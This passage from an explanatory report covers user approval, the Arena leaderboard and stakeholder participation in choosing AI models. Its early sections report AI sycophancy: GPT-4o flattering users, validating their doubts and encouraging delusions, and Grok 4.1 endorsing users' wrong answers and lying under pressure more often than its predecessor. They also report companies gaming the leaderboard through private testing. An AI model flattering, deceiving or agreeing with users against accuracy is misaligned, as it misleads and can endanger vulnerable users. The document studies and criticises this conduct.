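On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have been accurate or helpful. OpenAI said that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

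Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that a version of ChatGPT known inside the company as HH stood out among a handful of candidates in A/B testing. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to please and to keep conversations going. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable A/B results, and it chose to release HH.

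Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, in a fuller account, it added that the update had introduced a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

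Some specialists had noticed the problem before the launch, but the company overruled them because users in the test seemed happy. It is less clear why the public reaction differed from the test. Flattery may please people in a single answer but annoy them after two days of it. Or the people who complained may have been unusual, and most users may have gone on liking HH.

An average rating also cannot reveal serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in the conversations of 0.07% of users. An A/B test on 10,000 people would include about seven of them, too few to affect the result even if the new version was dangerous for all seven. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases were not confined to the few days when HH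 was in use, and news reports cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the version it restored was also too flattering, but the company wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

How often people return to a chatbot is an even more doubtful measure of its quality than how they rate its answers. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use did not necessarily cause these outcomes, because lonely people may use chatbots more. Still, the result means that a company cannot treat rising use as proof that its users are better off.

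### Protest brings a model back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) explains that one aim was to get rid of the confusing menu of models. Many people had never changed the default and so had missed a year of improvements. GPT-5 would pick a suitable underlying model for each prompt.

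Many users objected, and on 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, but not for free users. Altman said paying users would get "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on the social network X from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who ran a creative business called it a partner, and others mourned it as a friend. People also minded having no choice. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced on users, 52% made demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. The 52% figure is imprecise because it comes from so few posts, but the complaint fits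 the experiments in which a little control made people much more willing to use a model.

No benchmark would have shown that GPT-5 disrupted these people's work or felt cold to them. But some of the qualities they missed in GPT-4o may have made it risky. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusions, and Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found it better at detecting mental health problems. A user can prefer the warmer model and still be worse off with it. Still, plenty of adults used GPT-4o for fiction or brainstorming and came to no harm, so the risk to some users doesn't settle who should decide which model is offered.

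Unlike a benefit office, a chatbot company can avoid part of this conflict by offering several models at once. In late September 2025, however, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. Some users valued GPT-4o most for these conversations, so the switching limited the choice of model they had regained.

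### Protest fails to keep it

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. According to the company, their feedback had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

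The 0.1% figure understates demand among users who could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select the model. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1% is a lot of people. The figure is still good evidence that most paying users had switched to other models, though some may have done so because GPT-5.2 was the default.

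The second protest was larger than the first. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, and found that activity peaked around the retirement. OpenAI retired the model anyway. Only business and education customers got an extension, which let them keep GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until 3 April. The volume of protest evidently did not decide the matter. By February the company had a replacement it considered adequate and a usage figure to cite, neither of which it had in August.

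Wu used a language model to sort the posts by the reasons they gave. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% the quality or style of the answers, 29% users' rights, 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative, and 11% personalised help or a history of working together. A post could count under two headings. OpenAI can learn more from these reasons than from the 0.1% figure, because a company cannot tell from usage alone whether people stay with an old model out of habit or because the new one fails at something.

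These posts do not show what users in general wanted. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, and those in Lai's came from only 381, which averaged about four posts each. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. Hashtags and rating buttons also don't reach everyone affected by a chatbot. The relatives of someone whose delusions it encourages may never have used the chatbot themselves. Similarly, ratings from the benefit office's caseworkers would leave out its applicants.

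### How votes become a ranking

Public leaderboards let people compare models from different companies. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The website reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't favor a model because its name is famous.

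Counting each model's wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength β. The probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = e^(β_A) / (e^(β_A) + e^(β_B)).

This is the logistic curve from the discrete choice experiment, with a single score for each model instead of weights on its properties. Software fits the strengths to the votes in the same way, then converts them into points. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so for scores R_A and R_B

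P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announced in November that the company's new model led the leaderboard with 1483 points, a "commanding margin" of 31 over the best model from any other company. Putting 31 into the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0775)) ≈ 0.54, so voters would prefer Grok 4.1 to that rival about 54 times in 100, leaving ties aside. An organisation choosing between the two could reasonably ignore the difference and compare them on its own cases.

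A single score also assumes that if model A usually beats model B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. This assumption can be wrong when models are good at different things, or when voters want different things. If 60% of voters like effusive answers and 40% strongly dislike them, the effusive model leads by about 70 points, and its score doesn't show the minority's objection.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

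*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers, including the first author, worked for Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard and so has an interest in the rules.

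Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates a model's strength, because the highest score is usually partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal strength. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from the error. Arena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. The size of the simulated gain depends on how much the versions are assumed to vary, and the paper itself reports both a 100-point gain from ten versions and a 50-point gain from twenty. Arena estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50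 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

A rough calculation gives a gain between these figures. The copies' scores had margins of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The highest score among 27 identical models would then be about 20 points too high on average. An extra 20 points raises a model's predicted win rate against an equal model only from 50% to 53%, but is enough to move it several places up the table. More votes per version would shrink both the error and the gain, so Arena's 11 points is plausible too.

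If a model really is better at pleasing Arena's voters, new votes will not remove that advantage. Arena says that helping companies find their best models is good, which is true provided that the voters' favourite is also the best model for other purposes. In April 2025 Arena's operators complained that Meta had not made it clear that the Llama 4 version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone who chose Llama 4 because of its Arena score could have got a different model from the one the voters liked.

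Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, which could help them train models to suit its voters. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in one model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, not human votes. The experiment therefore does not measure the gain on the leaderboard itself, though Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard results closely track the leaderboard's.

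Arena also accused the critics of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. This dispute is mostly about labels. Singh and colleagues gave separate figures of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their trained weights published, a total of 38.6%.

The critics wanted Arena to publish every score and cap private testing at, say, three versions at a time. Arena promised only to state openly that every company may test several versions, to mark retired models, and to label some scores provisional. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, its score would be provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A company could still keep its failed versions secret.

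### Approval and other tests since then

After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and add an early trial phase for volunteers. Under such rules, users' approval can count in a model's favour but cannot override a failed test. In a similar case in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring had flagged more of its content.

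Commercial pressure works against such rules. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

User approval and sycophancy can still rise together, as they did with Grok 4.1. In early November 2025, xAI gave preliminary versions to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons, in which people preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time. In one test reported in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. The old model, Grok 4, gave sycophantic answers 7% of the time, while Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it did not. On a separate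 test of whether models lie under pressure, the rate of lying rose from 43% to 49% with reasoning and 46% without. xAI still released the model. These figures don't prove that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it agreed with them, since it also wrote more naturally. But a buyer who saw only the preference figure would not have known that the model had become more likely to endorse a user's mistake.

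During 2026, OpenAI continued to adjust its models to users' reactions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January it shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning because users preferred faster answers, and that a March update to the tone of GPT-5.3 directly reflected their feedback. Users can easily judge speed, but they often find it hard to spot errors that more reasoning would have prevented. Those who cared more about accuracy could still choose a setting for longer reasoning. OpenAI also gave more notice before retiring some models. In May it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 after 30 days and o3 after 90, compared with 15 for GPT-4o.

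Arena now also uses votes to select models directly. In early 2026, it launched a service that sends each prompt to the model it predicts will answer best, based on more than five million votes. Arena also ranks AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and one measure was how well an agent responds to correction. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, that measure rewarded an agent for fixing a mistake as soon as a user pointed it out, but not for needing fewer corrections. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026.

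## Surveys of guidance and practice: how often stakeholders reach the model, and why seldom

Individual cases cannot show how often stakeholders influence a model, so several research teams have reviewed many projects, surveyed people who build AI systems, or interviewed people who organise participation.

### Counting the projects

In 2023, Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. Stakeholders influenced the user interface in all 80 projects, for example how the system explains its output, but no project let them rule out AI. Only 8 projects let them give input on the type of model, the facts it uses, the training objective or the decision threshold. Because these are four different decisions, fewer than 8 projects may have consulted anyone about the type of model.

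Most of the contact was brief. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Of the 68 projects that collected stakeholders' preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 approached the stakeholders only once. Three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end.

Two later reviews sorted projects by the stage at which people took part. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 projects worldwide, mostly public, civic and humanitarian. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied how 37 projects recruited their participants.

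| Review | Projects | Involvement in the model | Involvement elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues | 80 | 8 (type of model, inputs, objective or threshold) | 80 (user interface), 8 (scope and purpose) |
| Mushkani | 131 | 9 (model development), 16 (model training) | 85 (defining the problem), 57 (evaluation) |
| Kim and colleagues | 37 | 5 (model design and training), 11 (all stages) | 11 (deployment and monitoring), 10 (building datasets) |

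Mushkani admitted only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, yet only 7% involved people in developing the model. Such involvement was also rare in the projects that Delgado and colleagues collected. In Mushkani's collection, 65% of projects involved people in defining the problem, whereas stakeholders helped to shape the system's purpose in only 10% of Delgado and colleagues' projects. This difference probably reflects who ran the projects. Communities led 39 of Mushkani's, while Delgado and colleagues drew theirs from computing conferences, where researchers often start with a system in mind.

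Kim and colleagues chose their 37 projects for variety and counted crowdsourced data labelling as participation. Stakeholders may have reached the model in up to 16 of the projects, which looks more encouraging, but because of those choices the percentages are weak evidence of how common any form of participation is.

### Who gets asked

Researchers or developers recruited the participants in 24 of the 37 projects, and participants started the collaboration in only 5. People who would use a system's output took part in 24 projects, people who supplied or labelled data in 23, and people the system would make decisions about in 14. In the benefit office, that would mean hearing from caseworkers more often than from applicants. Twenty projects did not fully document how they recruited each group, so readers cannot always tell whether the organisers looked for critics or recruited people they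 already knew.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks for recruitment. Writing to strangers worked less well. One interviewee's colleague had emailed dozens of local charities without starting any collaborations. Another interviewee had left out a whole group of stakeholders because the approvals needed to include them could have added years to the study. Recruiting through acquaintances is quick and often gives researchers a partner whom the community already trusts, but it brings in people who are likely to see the project's value. One interviewee made cold calls to avoid this bias.

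### Evaluation instead of development

Some organisers think that stakeholders should evaluate models rather than help to develop them. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people, mostly at universities or civil society groups, who had organised participation in machine-learning projects. Although they looked for projects that other researchers regarded as good examples of collaboration, most interviewees still named model development as the hardest stage to open to participants.

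The organisers gave two reasons. Development is technically complicated, so people without training would need a lot of support to take part. It may also matter less to them than the stages before and after it. One organiser said, "Once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there." Another pointed out that developers can quickly produce a new version in response to comments, whereas evaluation is where people find out whether the system works for them.

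This is a reasonable way to use people's time, and it fits the argument that specialists can often choose between algorithms by testing once someone has set the goals. But evaluators can influence the choice between models only if they evaluate more than one. If the benefit office shows its caseworkers only Model B, they can report that it raises too many false alarms, but they can't discover that Model A raises a third as many.

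Evaluators also need some power over what happens after the evaluation. In some projects in the Global South, local experts tested a model's output and decided whether it improved on the existing system and was ready for use, which in effect gave them a veto. Elsewhere the organisers disagreed about who should evaluate. Some wanted to bring back the people who had collected the data, while others preferred the intended users, such as general practitioners rather than the specialists who had labelled the cases.

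Few organisers had managed to involve people who are affected by a system but do not use it. One said that medical projects were "nowhere near" having patients take part in developing algorithms, and another doubted that someone who only consumes a product needs to be included. A patient misdiagnosed by a model would probably disagree with the second organiser, but Cooper and Zafiroglu did not interview any participants who could have offered that view.

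### What guidance wants and what companies want

Official guidance recommends much more involvement. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups. Twenty-six organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power, and 26 to understand the setting in which a system will operate. Twenty-two hoped to anticipate risks, 16 to increase public understanding and trust, and 15 to allow public scrutiny.

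The passages that Kallina and colleagues quote are about objectives, risks, design in general and monitoring. The Montréal Declaration, for example, calls for citizens to deliberate on the objectives of AI systems and the limits of their use. None of the quoted passages recommends asking anyone to choose between algorithms, so a company could follow this advice and still leave that choice to its engineers.

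To compare the guidance with practice, Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who worked on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one system that each person had worked on.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Involved stakeholders to understand their needs | 58% |
| Involved them to make the system easier to use | 48% |
| Involved them to meet legal requirements | 28% |
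| Involved them to increase public trust | 14% |
| Involved them to give agency to people the system affects | 11% |
| System affects people who do not use it | 32% |
| Involved such people | 11% |
| System affects the general public | 28% |
| Involved the general public | 4% |

Kallina and colleagues conclude that companies involve stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons. The interviews support this better than the survey, in which the researchers classed "understanding stakeholders' needs" as a commercial motive, although a developer who wanted to protect benefit applicants would have ticked the same box. Eight of the ten interviewees described possible conflicts between what stakeholders might say and what the company wanted to sell. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared about the publicity: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our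 numbers, we'll do a bit". Seven said findings from involving stakeholders could also contradict what managers or colleagues already believed the system should do.

Respondents whose systems affected non-users were not significantly more likely to involve them. Only about 14 of the 130 had involved such people, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The sample was largely British and male, and it probably contained a larger share of people interested in stakeholder involvement than the industry does, because the recruitment material used the term. If so, involvement is probably less common in the industry than these figures suggest.

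### What the rules require

If commercial motives favour customers, the law could still require companies to hear from other people, but the binding duties in the European Union's AI Act are narrower than the line Kallina and colleagues quote from it. That line, about promoting "stakeholders' participation" in design, comes from the Act's chapter on voluntary codes of conduct.

The oldest of them is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment. A model that screens benefit applicants would almost certainly need one. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate" and without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to security. It doesn't have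 to follow those views, but European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that it should record its reasons if it goes against them or decides not to ask for them. Amsterdam did about as much as the article asks when it consulted its Participation Council on Smart Check and then continued with the project.

The views people give under Article 35(9) are about "the intended processing", which could include which facts a model uses and perhaps whether anyone can explain its scores. But the article doesn't require the organisation to present alternative models, and an assessment may begin after a team has chosen a model.

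The AI Act adds two duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow, how humans will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. A recital suggests consulting the people affected, but it is not binding.

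Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system on them in the workplace. It does not require employers to consult them or obtain their consent. It applies to systems that workers are subject to, such as software that allocates tasks or rates performance, so it may not cover caseworkers who merely receive a model's flags.

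Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and both articles are in Section 3. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the rules apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says the amendments also bring "greater allowances" for the Article 27 assessments.

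The Act addresses algorithms in one place, Annex IV, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to document the general logic of its algorithms, its key design choices and what the system optimises. The provider keeps this documentation for the authorities, and nobody has to show it to an applicant or a caseworker.

German employees have a stronger right. In a private company with a works council, an elected body that represents the staff, the employer needs the council's agreement under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board makes a binding decision. Section 90 also requires the employer to inform and consult the council in good time about planned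 uses of AI that change how people work. Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI.

If a German bank wanted a credit model that records how often each loan officer overrules it, the works council could hold up the system until the bank agreed to stop recording names. The council could also use this power to obtain information about the model. But the right exists to limit surveillance of staff, so it gives the council no say over how many reliable borrowers the model turns away, and the borrowers have no seat on the council. Public offices have staff councils instead, with similar rights under separate laws.

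The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published the country's best-known general guidance, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations collect and use feedback from people outside the development team, and consult users and affected communities when assessing a system, "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". It also recommends that they define the methods a system will use, such as classifiers or recommenders, but does not connect that step with the consultation. An organisation could therefore follow the framework fully without asking anyone whether to use logistic regression or a random forest.

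### Cost and time

Organisers mention money and time more than anything else. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reports four workshops with 20 researchers, practitioners and civil society advocates in Montréal. One participant said that monthly meetings were possible "only if the budget covers childcare and travel for community members". Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that community organisations also need payment for their staff, and that funders rarely pay to maintain a system after the research ends. Three of the five interviewees said that charities were no longer using the algorithms built for them.

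*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In two of them, teams wanted outside experts to help evaluate a model but could not arrange this because the schedules conflicted and the budget was too small. More than 120 of the studies described responsible AI work, which includes such consultation, as a lower priority for companies than building and releasing products.

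The participants' time is limited too. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees thought full participation would mean people "literally coming to the office with me and making every decision with me". That is an unreasonably high standard. Choosing between two trained models is a single decision that a group could make in a few meetings, so a lack of time better explains why stakeholders don't attend every engineering discussion than why they never see the shortlist of models.

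### Confidentiality

In Deng and colleagues' review, every study of responsible AI in healthcare reported that privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians. Managers in several industries were also reluctant to show unfinished products to outsiders. Companies that want to reach a marginalised group may not be allowed to collect the demographic data that would help them find its members.

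These are serious obstacles for anyone who needs to inspect individual records. They matter less for model selection, because a panel comparing Models A and B needs to know how many people each wrongly flags, not who they are. A company may still want to keep its error rates from competitors, but it could ask panel members to sign a confidentiality agreement, as it presumably does with consultants.

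### Late timing

Involvement usually begins once there is something to show. Among Kallina and colleagues' respondents, the most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), and eight of the ten interviewees said that most work with outside stakeholders came late. None of the interviewees had identified a system's objectives together with its users or the people it affected. Managers or client companies set the objectives, and only three interviewees used outside views to check whether they were worth pursuing.

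Practice has changed since the early studies, but mostly late in development. Deng and colleagues found little evidence before 2022 that companies involved users in responsible AI work. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly reported users helping to test and audit systems, or trying to provoke harmful behaviour so that developers can fix it. The companies still tend to bring users in after finalising the core features. By then a team has often discarded the other candidate models, and reopening the choice would delay the release.

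### Bought-in models

Organisations that buy a finished model, or build on one that another company has trained, cannot choose its algorithm. Deng and colleagues report that responsibility is then spread across companies. The firm that trained the model may know nothing about the people who use it, and the firm that does know them may not understand why the model works as it does.

The buyer still has to choose between products, though, and applicants or caseworkers could help judge their error rates, explanations and costs. Buying might make this easier, because the products exist before the office has spent money on development.

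Ajmani and colleagues conclude that participatory ideals are "structurally unachievable" as things stand and that change will need measures such as regulation. That seems too pessimistic about model selection, since a few projects have involved stakeholders in it, but it's more convincing as an explanation of why so few have. A manager who consults stakeholders bears the cost and the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

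### Projects that nobody publishes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were willing to publish or talk. Delgado and colleagues searched computing conferences for terms such as "participatory design", so they could have missed projects that used other words or appeared only in policy reports. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and warns that the catalogue is not a census. Cooper and Zafiroglu contacted 34 people and interviewed 18, of whom only two worked in industry and one in government. Many others in those sectors were unavailable because of their workload or worries about anonymity.

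Organisations that publish papers about participation probably involve people more than most, so the share of all AI projects in which stakeholders influence the model could be well below 10%. But some organisations may involve people without calling it participation. For example, a hospital committee of doctors and nurses that compares three diagnostic products is choosing a model, but a search for "participatory AI" would not find it.

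The reviews could miss most of the cases in which stakeholders help choose a model. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose one AI project in twenty describes itself as participatory and a tenth of those involve stakeholders in choosing the model. If no other projects do so, the overall share is 0.5%. If 2% of the other projects let staff choose between products, the share rises to 2.4%, and the reviews would miss about four-fifths of the cases. Deng and colleagues list procurement staff, who buy AI systems for their organisations, among the roles that researchers have neglected.

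A review of published projects can record that people contributed, but may not be able to establish whether their contributions changed the model. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) examines a case in which residents attended workshops and labelled images for a system that generates pictures of urban spaces. The project's documents describe how the developers used the labels in training and evaluation, but do not connect any particular comment to a change in the model's behaviour.

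## How involvement can be organised, step by step

None of the projects described so far took stakeholders from an open question to a binding choice between several trained models. But people have tried most of the parts separately, and an office could assemble a procedure from them. Simson and colleagues recommend an eight-step workflow: decide whom to ask, list the decisions, find the feasible options, pick the decisions to present, word them, run a pilot, collect the answers and act on them. Their workflow covers everything from data to evaluation. The steps below adapt it to the narrower job of choosing from a shortlist, and add what happens before and after.

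| Step | What the office does | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the question | Confirms that the choice is open and says whom the result binds | Proposed; several disappointing projects skipped it |
| 2. Recruit | Invites the staff who will use the model and, separately, the people it will score | Tried often, but less often with the people scored |
| 3. Shortlist | Sets minimum standards, trains varied candidates and allows "none of these" | Specialists compare models routinely; the "none" option is a proposal |
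| 4. Translate | Turns error rates into numbers of people and hours of work | Prototypes exist |
| 5. Check understanding | Finds out whether people have grasped the options | Tried in part |
| 6. Ask | Collects preferences by ballot, weights or discussion | Tested, mostly on hypothetical systems |
| 7. Combine | Applies a rule announced beforehand | Well understood in theory; built into the food-donation system |
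| 8. Decide and review | Publishes the decision and its reasons, and sets a review date | Proposed |

### Step 1: establish that the choice is open

Before inviting anyone, the office should write down which decisions are still open, which ones a law or contract has already settled, and whether the panel's answer will be advice, a veto or a binding decision. Advice suits an agency that cannot legally hand over its authority, and it makes clear who is responsible. A binding vote gives people more reason to spend their time on the panel.

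The panel also needs a way to say that there should be no model. The simplest is a yes-or-no vote before development starts, but many people cannot answer until they know how well a model would work. Bachmann and colleagues therefore focus on conditional approval. Stakeholders agree at the start on a few metrics and the limits the finished system must meet, and the office may not use a system that fails to meet them.

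A manager can check whether the choice is open by writing down what the office will do if the panel picks the model the manager likes least. If the panel's pick would not change the office's decision, the office should inform people rather than pretend to consult them.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe what can happen when a team does not consult users early enough. They piloted a method for outside experts to assess how organisations build AI. One pilot examined a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm. A leader there said the project arose from the business's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI. The team did not adequately consult the staff who were meant to use the tool and, a designer said, ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The staff responded badly to the tool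 in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

The second pilot concerned a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. Three successive teams had worked on the project. With that much turnover, a manager's spoken promise to a panel may be forgotten unless somebody writes it down.

### Step 2: recruit operators and the people scored separately

In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) distinguish developers, auditors, experts in the field and "decision subjects", the people the system makes decisions about. In the benefit office, caseworkers are the experts in the field and applicants are the decision subjects. If organisers invite only "users", they will get caseworkers and not applicants.

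The two groups should at least meet separately at first. Caseworkers have power over applicants, and an applicant may not want to describe a humiliating home visit in front of the people who order such visits. Separate meetings also show where the groups disagree, which a mixed panel's total would hide. But the groups cannot learn from each other if they never meet, and a caseworker may not know what an investigation is like for the family. The office could hold one meeting with each group and then a joint one.

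Applicants who cannot attend might send a representative. Bachmann and colleagues suggest advocacy organisations and similar intermediaries, which may have the technical expertise that most members of the public lack. But an organisation and its members may want different things, so the office should still hear from some applicants directly.

If some groups' votes are to count for more than others', Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body to set the weights, for example a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that the developers cannot quietly reduce a group's influence. Setting up such a body would be a lot of work for one model in one city. The city council could set the weights in an afternoon, provided it does so before anyone votes.

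The usual failure is to leave out the people a system affects. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed their method to include affected communities, but none of the seven people they interviewed about the housing system needed housing. One of the staff who used the system thought that people who needed housing might not understand the interview questions at all. If so, the interviewers should rewrite the questions, as Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues recommend for anyone without technical training.

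### Step 3: set minimum standards and draw up a varied shortlist

Specialists should remove any model that breaks the law, leaks personal data, costs more than the office can pay, does worse than the present process, or is worse than another candidate on every count. Bachmann and colleagues propose a similar filter, under which people choose only among models powerful enough for the task. They also warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion. The office can guard against this by publishing the standards before training starts and, afterwards, a list of the rejected models with the reason for each.

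The shortlist must also offer a real choice. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues provide a rubric that grades each part of a project at four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. A team is lagging if it considered only one type of model. It is industry-leading if it tried a sufficient selection of models, ran initial experiments, and justified its final choice by weighing accuracy, fairness, interpretability and computing time.

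Suppose the benefit office adds a boosted-trees model to its two candidates. (This Model C is new, and replaces the near-copy of Model A in the earlier example of ties.)

| For every 1,000 applications | Model A (logistic regression) | Model B (random forest) | Model C (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed review, missed | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Needed no review, flagged | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
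| Flagged in all | 115 | 220 | 170 |
| Facts used about each applicant | 8 | 15 | 30 |

If one miss is as bad as r false alarms, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 30r + 45 for model A, 15r + 135 for B and 20r + 90 for C. Model A does the least harm when r is below 4.5, C when r is between 4.5 and 9, and B when r is above 9. All three should stay under consideration, because which one is best depends on how bad a stakeholder thinks a miss is.

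"None of these" works better as a separate question than as a fourth option on the ballot. Each person first marks every model as acceptable or unacceptable and then ranks all three, so they can prefer A to B while rejecting both. The office should say in advance what it will do if a majority rejects every model, such as keeping the present process or asking the specialists to try again under a new limit. Otherwise people may accept a model they dislike because they fear something worse.

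A bad shortlist is easy to spot once somebody looks. The models may be so similar that the choice hardly matters, or the list may contain the manager's favourite and two models that no one would pick.

### Step 4: turn the models into consequences

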